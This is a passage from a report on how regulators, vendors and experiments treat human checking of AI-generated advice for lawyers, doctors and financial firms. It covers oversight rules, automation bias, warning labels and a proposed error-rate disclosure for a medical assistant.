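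These suggestions are for the people who run a firm's compliance system. An analyst wouldn't learn from them which figures in an AI-written summary to recalculate, and a firm could follow them without anyone checking that summary. Like a vendor's spot checks, a review of 40 out of 2,000 monthly summaries could find recurring faults, but any particular summary would have a 98% chance of not being reviewed. An adviser who hears about "human-in-the-loop review" could easily overestimate what it covers.

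Two law firms' accounts of the 2026 report show that FINRA leaves much to each brokerage. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) says FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures as their use of technology changes. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises firms to make sure their marketing doesn't overstate what they do with AI. The same advice applies to brokerages' claims about supervision. If a brokerage tells clients that its advisers review all AI-generated research, it needs procedures that make the statement true.

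FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. In *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, Almazora (2026) writes that a quarter of member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The regulator warned about agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, working with little or no human validation. It suggested that firms keep agents away from trading, payment and account-modification systems, log their actions, and decide who has the authority to shut them down. Most of these measures limit the damage from errors that people miss. That is probably more realistic than asking a person to approve every step, but it won't help an adviser judge whether a written answer is right.

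The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also chosen examples over a fixed procedure. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects good and poor practices from its supervisory work and AI testing programmes. A law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the collection as a way to help firms apply existing rules. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published a month later, sets out expectations for technology providers as well as financial firms. But regulatory obligations remain with the firm using the AI and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). So an adviser's firm can't pass these obligations to a vendor that promised expert oversight.

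### The EU's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act deals with over-trust more directly. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide to disregard it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

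Being aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since a course on AI did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. The EU AI Act generally doesn't require anyone to check each output, except for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. A mistake by one of these systems could lead to the arrest of the wrong person. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

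Many assistants for professionals will fall outside Article 14. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not a law firm's ordinary research tool. The requirements also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety laws, which can include medical devices. Software that a hospital buys in December 2026 may not yet meet the Article 14 standard.

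### What a missing AI label means

Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, could mislead readers in a different way. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Disclosure isn't required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

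An accountant who reads an unlabelled article about a change in tax law on a consulting firm's website can't tell from the missing label whether a person wrote it or AI wrote it and an editor reviewed it. The firm may also have broken the rule, or published the article before the rule applied. The exemption doesn't specify that an editor must check every figure against the legislation, so one who read only for clarity could have missed a wrong tax rate.

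The rule also covers only published text, so it doesn't require a label on a private memo from a colleague or a doctor's note in a patient's record, even if no one has reviewed it. Professionals who get used to seeing AI labels in public may wrongly assume that a person wrote or checked any unlabeled text they see at work.

The table compares the main texts on what a professional should check. "Not specified" means the text leaves the decision to the professional or their employer.

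| Text | Output to check | What to check it against | How thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512, court filings | Analysis and citations | Not specified | Enough to correct errors and omissions |
| ABA Opinion 512, other work | Depends on the task | The original documents, in its contracts example | Depends on the tool and task; a test on a smaller set may be enough |
| Sixth Circuit in *Farris* | Citations and the claims they support | The cited authorities | Every citation |
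| High Court in *Ayinde* | AI legal research | Legislation, judgments and reputable legal databases | Before any professional use |
| FDA guidance | Treatment and diagnostic recommendations | Sources and patient data shown by the vendor | Doctors must be able to review the basis |
| State medical boards' federation | Treatment suggestions | Medical evidence | Enough to justify the decision |
| FINRA 2026 report | Model outputs in general | Not specified | Firms may consider regular checks |
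| AI Act, Article 14 | Outputs of high-risk systems | Not specified | In proportion to the risk, with two people for remote identification |

### When everyone relies on someone else's oversight

LexisNexis uses "human oversight" to mean the experts who help design and improve its product, while Article 14 uses it to mean the people who oversee a system in use. A vendor can therefore cite human oversight as a reason to trust its product, even though the rules make oversight the customer's job. The vendor and the customer may then each believe that the other has checked the answer.

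The blood thinner example shows how this could happen in a hospital. Suppose a vendor advertises an assistant "developed with physician oversight". The vendor's specialists marked 92% of the test answers correct. The product shows doctors the sources for each recommendation and meets the FDA's other criteria, so the agency doesn't regulate it as a device. The specialists' work reassures the hospital's purchasing committee, which approves the assistant and adopts a policy that "clinicians must maintain appropriate oversight of AI outputs".

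A doctor then asks about the 82-year-old patient, and the assistant recommends a lower dose based on age alone. The doctor accepts the answer, knowing that specialists tested the product and the hospital approved it. The hospital pharmacist sees a doctor's prescription for a dose that would be correct for some patients, and dispenses it. Several qualified people have been involved, but none of them has compared this patient's weight and kidney function with the label.

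The doctor is still responsible for the prescription, but the hospital could have made the mistake less likely with a policy that specified who checks the dose, against what source, and when. For example: "Before changing a blood thinner dose, the prescriber compares the patient's age, weight and kidney function with the current drug label and records the result." The pharmacist could then look for the recorded result instead of assuming that the doctor had checked. If the hospital wanted the pharmacist to repeat the comparison, the policy would have to require that too.

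The vendor could also describe what its physicians did, instead of making a general claim, and say that none of them had seen this recommendation. Otherwise, the hospital's committee might count the vendor's oversight and the doctor's as two checks on the dose, even though the vendor's physicians had only tested other answers.

### Why the standards are flexible

Regulators and professional bodies have good reasons not to prescribe a procedure for every answer. The ABA says that AI tools are changing quickly and that lawyers use them for very different tasks. A list of ideas for a negotiation needs less checking than a brief. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral so that it doesn't need new ones for each product. A small broker may also need different controls from a large bank. Article 14 similarly requires oversight to match a system's risks, its autonomy and how people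 use it.

The FDA also wanted its January 2026 revisions to this guidance and a related document to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation, its commissioner said, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger call it unusual for the agency to make changes of this size without first seeking public comment. Lighter regulation could get useful tools to doctors sooner, which supporters of the under-use view would welcome. It also makes the doctor's own check more important, because the FDA will have examined fewer of those tools.

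A detailed rule can also become outdated. In 2023, after *Mata v. Avianca*, a professional body might reasonably have told lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists. Lawyers who followed that rule would have missed the errors in *Farris*, where the cases were real. And if a rule required professionals to verify every sentence, they might tick a box without checking, since full verification could take longer than doing the work without AI.

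But a flexible standard asks professionals to decide, when they most want to finish, how much checking is enough. A lawyer with 30 citations to check and a deadline has an incentive to conclude that a trusted legal tool needs little verification. A short list of compulsory checks would reduce this problem, though it wouldn't cover everything. Courts already have a compulsory check for citations, and hospitals could add one for high-risk drugs. Banks could require staff to recalculate any AI-generated figure that determines whether a customer gets a loan, but let them decide how carefully to review internal meeting notes.

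### Whether guidance changes behaviour

There is very little evidence that guidance makes professionals check more. In *Ayinde*, the High Court reviewed the existing guidance for lawyers and concluded that it was not enough on its own. The judges called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make lawyers follow it. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that financial firms are using AI more than ever but few have clear policies on human oversight. This suggests that firms often don't turn general guidance into specific instructions, though it doesn't prove that their staff skip checks.

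Even firms with AI policies may not know whether those policies work. In 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, reviewed how the six largest audit firms approved automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. The Delaware lawyer who filed false citations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he presumably knew its policy better than most of his colleagues.

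Counts of court cases can't show whether guidance prevents errors. In Charlotin's database, US entries involving lawyers rose steeply in the year after Opinion 512, but lawyers were also using AI more and other people were looking harder for mistakes. Better AI may explain much of the more recent fall in the worldwide count. Guidance might have prevented many errors during the rise and contributed nothing to the fall, or the reverse.

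A better test is possible because US states and courts adopt guidance at different times. Researchers could draw random samples of filings before and after one state adopts a rule, and over the same period in a state that doesn't. They could use software to find citations to cases that don't exist, then have lawyers read a smaller sample for real cases that a brief misdescribes. If 1% of filings contained an invented case and the rule halved that share, researchers would need about 4,700 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in that state alone. Comparing the two states would take more filings, because both trends would be uncertain. But the second state is necessary because better AI models could reduce invented citations even if the rule had no effect.

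## Which warnings, labels and workflows bring trust into line with accuracy

Vendors could try to reduce the excessive trust that vague claims may create among professionals by warning users about mistakes, publishing error rates or having an outside body certify the product. Experiments give this approach some support, but many warnings only make people follow AI less often, without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

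### How to measure calibration

When people answer a question both before and after seeing the AI's answer, researchers can calculate two rates:

acceptance of right answers = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

acceptance of wrong answers = right first answers abandoned after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

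A perfectly calibrated user would accept all of the AI's right answers and none of its wrong ones, so either rate can mislead when reported alone. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept 487 of their 569 right answers when the AI was wrong, which means they accepted only about 14% of its wrong advice. But they also corrected only 139 of their 1,384 wrong answers, or 10%, when the AI was right. They ignored nearly all of the AI's advice, and their accuracy hardly improved.

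A warning can have the same effect. In the invented example below, a doctor and an AI assistant disagree about 100 patients, and each is right in 50 of those cases.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 65 of 100 |
| Warning | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 65 of 100 |

The vendor could truthfully say that its warning had halved over-reliance, even though the doctor makes as many mistakes as before. With a better assistant, one that was right about 80 of the 100 patients, the same change in both rates would reduce the doctor's correct decisions from 68 to 56.

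A warning shown beside every answer does not indicate which answers are wrong, so it can improve judgement only if it prompts people to look for errors they are able to find.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. Their 400 online participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. After answering each one, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. One group also saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice. For another, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain about. A third group got guidance without a direct answer, and a control group got the ordinary advice.

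The changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the AI's advice in general, including when it was good. Only the disclaimer improved their ability to choose between their own answer and the AI's, and only on the logic questions. This may be because people can recheck a logical argument but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. Leaving out the direct answer helped people stick to their own right answers, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the AI than when they chose correctly.

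*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports more encouraging, though uneven, results. In three experiments, people with no medical role classified images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same 60/40 or 40/60 split.

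In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The other two experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online and used a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
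| First | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| Second | About 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| Third | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The warnings did not make participants noticeably worse on the other samples, so they weren't rejecting everything. But in the third experiment, the small difference between the warned and unwarned groups could easily have been due to chance, and both did far worse than people without AI. The warnings most likely worked in the first two experiments because participants could easily check the AI's answer by looking at the cells on the screen. Checking a drug dose takes more work, since a doctor has to open the drug label and the patient's chart.

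Some students in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, rather than that 20% were wrong. They made errors on 20% of the samples, which put them between the other two groups, although the difference between the two wordings could have been chance. The students who had read neither figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. This was the closest of the three groups' estimates to the true 17%, yet these students had followed its bad advice most often.

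The warning may have a more lasting benefit, since people who used the AI without it seem to have learned the AI's mistake. When Vicente and Matute switched the AI off in the third experiment, these people still got 24% of the same kind of sample wrong. Those who had read the warning got 15% wrong, and those who had never had AI help got 6% wrong.

### Certification labels

A certification label is meant to spare users from judging a product themselves. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested such labels in three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to evaluate applications or, for some in the third experiment, imagined an AI that recommended music. Some participants saw a label for trustworthy AI. In the third experiment, they also read that "a panel of experts" verified that products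 met the label's criteria, which closely resembles a vendor's claim of expert evaluation.

The label raised people's belief in the system's competence in all three experiments. The increase was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the third experiment, which had a more representative sample, and over two points in the second. A version of the label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised that belief by another half point, although the principles gave no information about how often MyJob was right. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less.

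The systems didn't exist, so the labels couldn't reflect their accuracy. The experiments show that a label can make people trust a product, but not that the product deserves it. They also measured attitudes and intentions, which are a poor guide to whether people accept an AI's suggestions. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between reported trust in an AI and agreement with its suggestions among the 298 people who completed an experiment, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

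A label with several levels can lower trust as well as raise it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 members of the public imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light. Trust rose from red to green, even though Pfeuffer had assigned the lights at random. Participants rated products with no light about the same as those with a yellow one. Advertising slogans, such as a claim that a product listens and thinks things through, made no difference to trust.

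That last result is weak evidence against the idea that any reassuring phrase would work, though people may be more sceptical of a slogan for a fridge than of a statement about physicians. The main result suggests that people would respond to a light that reflected measured accuracy, but just as readily to one that reflected something else, such as good data protection. A doctor could easily take a green light for privacy to mean that the doses are right.

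### Signals about a particular answer

A signal that changes from one answer to the next can show professionals which answers to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating. The ratings were averages of those given by three AI models from different families.

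The physicians with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is among the best evidence that a change to the display can help professionals. But the physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The 7.6 points also combine cases with and without errors, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from catching more wrong advice and how much from making better use of right advice.

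The traffic light could be useful because it directs a doctor to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 92 answers in 100 right, and the light turns red for 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It will be red for about 16 answers, including six of the eight errors. A doctor who checks those 16 carefully could catch six errors, whereas checking 16 at random would catch only one or two. The 84 green answers would still contain one or two errors, and the doctor would have less reason to look for them.

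The ratings could also fail just when doctors need them. If three AI models each miss a particular error one time in five, independently of one another, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if they have learned the same mistake from similar texts, all three could miss it nearly one time in five, and doctors would see a green light each time they did.

Accuracy figures also go out of date. In Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues' *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

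Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly. The last block included an extra clue: the sound and the on-screen picture came from different recordings. Everyone had seen the 96% figure, so the study can't show how much it contributed, but seeing it evidently didn't help them notice that it no longer applied. A hospital that relies on such figures has to keep measuring them, because its doctors may not notice when the tool gets worse.

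Showing users an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. It helped people judge accuracy in Smyth's experiments, but of the three changes Bo and colleagues tested, highlighting uncertain words affected reliance least. A highlight can reflect uncertainty about which of two synonyms to use rather than about the fact, so it doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

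Links to sources are more informative. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors who rated its sources thought at least one supported the answer, and on 66% of the others. It was therefore sensible for doctors to take support into account, but it went with higher acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
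|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI | 77% | 65% |
| None supports the AI | 34% | 8% |

The gap between the rates for right and wrong answers was 26 points when doctors saw no support and 12 when they did, although the rates for wrong answers come from just 48 decisions. The software already highlighted relevant sentences, but doctors may have mistaken a passage about the right disease or drug for proof even if it didn't contain the fact that settled the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that show whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject.

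### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Many people recommend that professionals make their own decision before seeing the AI's, so that they have a reason to question a wrong answer. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this reduced over-reliance, and another in which veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often.

Their own experiment found the opposite. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of them. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the others had to make their own first. Those who decided first were significantly more likely to accept the wrong predictions. Deciding first multiplied the odds of acceptance by an estimated factor of about 1.6, which would raise a 40% chance of accepting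 a wrong prediction to about 51%.

These were members of the public with nothing at stake, but Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit among physicians and medical students either. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, those who classified the heart sound first got 52% of their final answers right, while those who saw the AI's classification first got 65%. The participants who judged first also became less confident in their own classifications as the AI got worse, even though their unaided accuracy did not fall. They apparently took disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were mistaken.

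Letting people choose when to see advice doesn't clearly help. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who asked for the AI's advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically. Those who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's errors but made more mistakes when its advice would have been right. Overall performance stayed about the same.

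Whether the doctor or the AI answers first may matter less than whether the AI is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. Recording the doctor's own answer first still has one clear advantage: it lets a hospital calculate both acceptance rates. The hospital could do this for a sample of cases rather than for every patient.

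### What 95% accuracy means for 40 citations

A specific error rate is more useful than "expert oversight" because a professional can apply it to the work at hand. Take a legal memo with 40 citations, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one citation is wrong is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

At 98% accuracy, the chance of at least one wrong citation is still about 55%. For a 95% chance that every citation in the memo is right, each one would need to be about 99.87% likely to be right, or about one error in 780.

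The warning "expect about two wrong citations in a memo of 40" makes the need to check more obvious than "95% accurate", which describes the same tool but sounds reassuring. If a lawyer checks only half of those 40 citations, there is still a 64% chance that the other 20 contain an error.

Real errors tend to cluster. If the AI misunderstands one decision and cites it four times, all four citations may be wrong. At the same average accuracy, clustering would leave more memos free of errors and put more errors in the rest. In the extreme case, where the 40 citations in a memo are either all right or all wrong, only 5% of memos would contain an error. A vendor could remove this uncertainty by also publishing the share of memos in which reviewers found no wrong citations.

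### A more specific supervision claim

Imagine that the vendor of a medical assistant advertises it with this sentence:

> Our clinical answers are developed with expert physician and pharmacist oversight.

The following replacement is a proposal, with invented figures. It would appear beside the answer, where the doctor decides what to do:

> No person has checked this answer. In October 2026, six hospital pharmacists checked this version's answers to 500 dosing questions against the current drug labels and found 40 wrong (8%). The most common error was leaving out a condition. Each month, our pharmacists read a random one in 1,000 answers, after users have received them. Before you change a dose, check each condition in the linked label against your patient's chart.

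The evidence for this wording is uneven. Vicente and Matute's results with students give some reason to state the share of wrong answers instead of the share of right ones. Schlicker and colleagues' results give good reason to include the date and version, since an old accuracy figure may no longer apply. The last sentence of the notice specifies what to compare because the dermatologists often accepted wrong answers even after reading the sources. Those experiments don't show whether such an instruction makes doctors check more.

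The statement "No person has checked this answer" corrects the false belief most directly, but it has the least experimental support. In the hiring experiment, participants gave AI advice more weight when a colleague had checked it. Telling professionals that no one has checked an answer would therefore probably reduce the weight they give it, but it might do so whether the answer is right or wrong.

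The sentence about monthly reviews could make doctors trust the answers too much, because a hurried doctor might remember only that pharmacists read the answers. The sentence is accurate, and a hospital's purchasing committee should know about the reviews. If testing showed that the sentence had this effect on doctors, the vendor should move it to the documents for purchasers.

The notice would also be the same for every answer, so people may soon stop reading it. The vendor could add a patient-specific line that directs the doctor to a gap in the answer, such as "The chart contains no kidney test from the past year."

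The vendor could then test the old and new wording with doctors, using some answers with planted errors, and publish how often the doctors accepted right answers and wrong ones. If the notice cut acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 20% while acceptance of right answers stayed at 70%, the doctor who disagreed with the assistant about 100 patients would make 75 correct decisions instead of 65.
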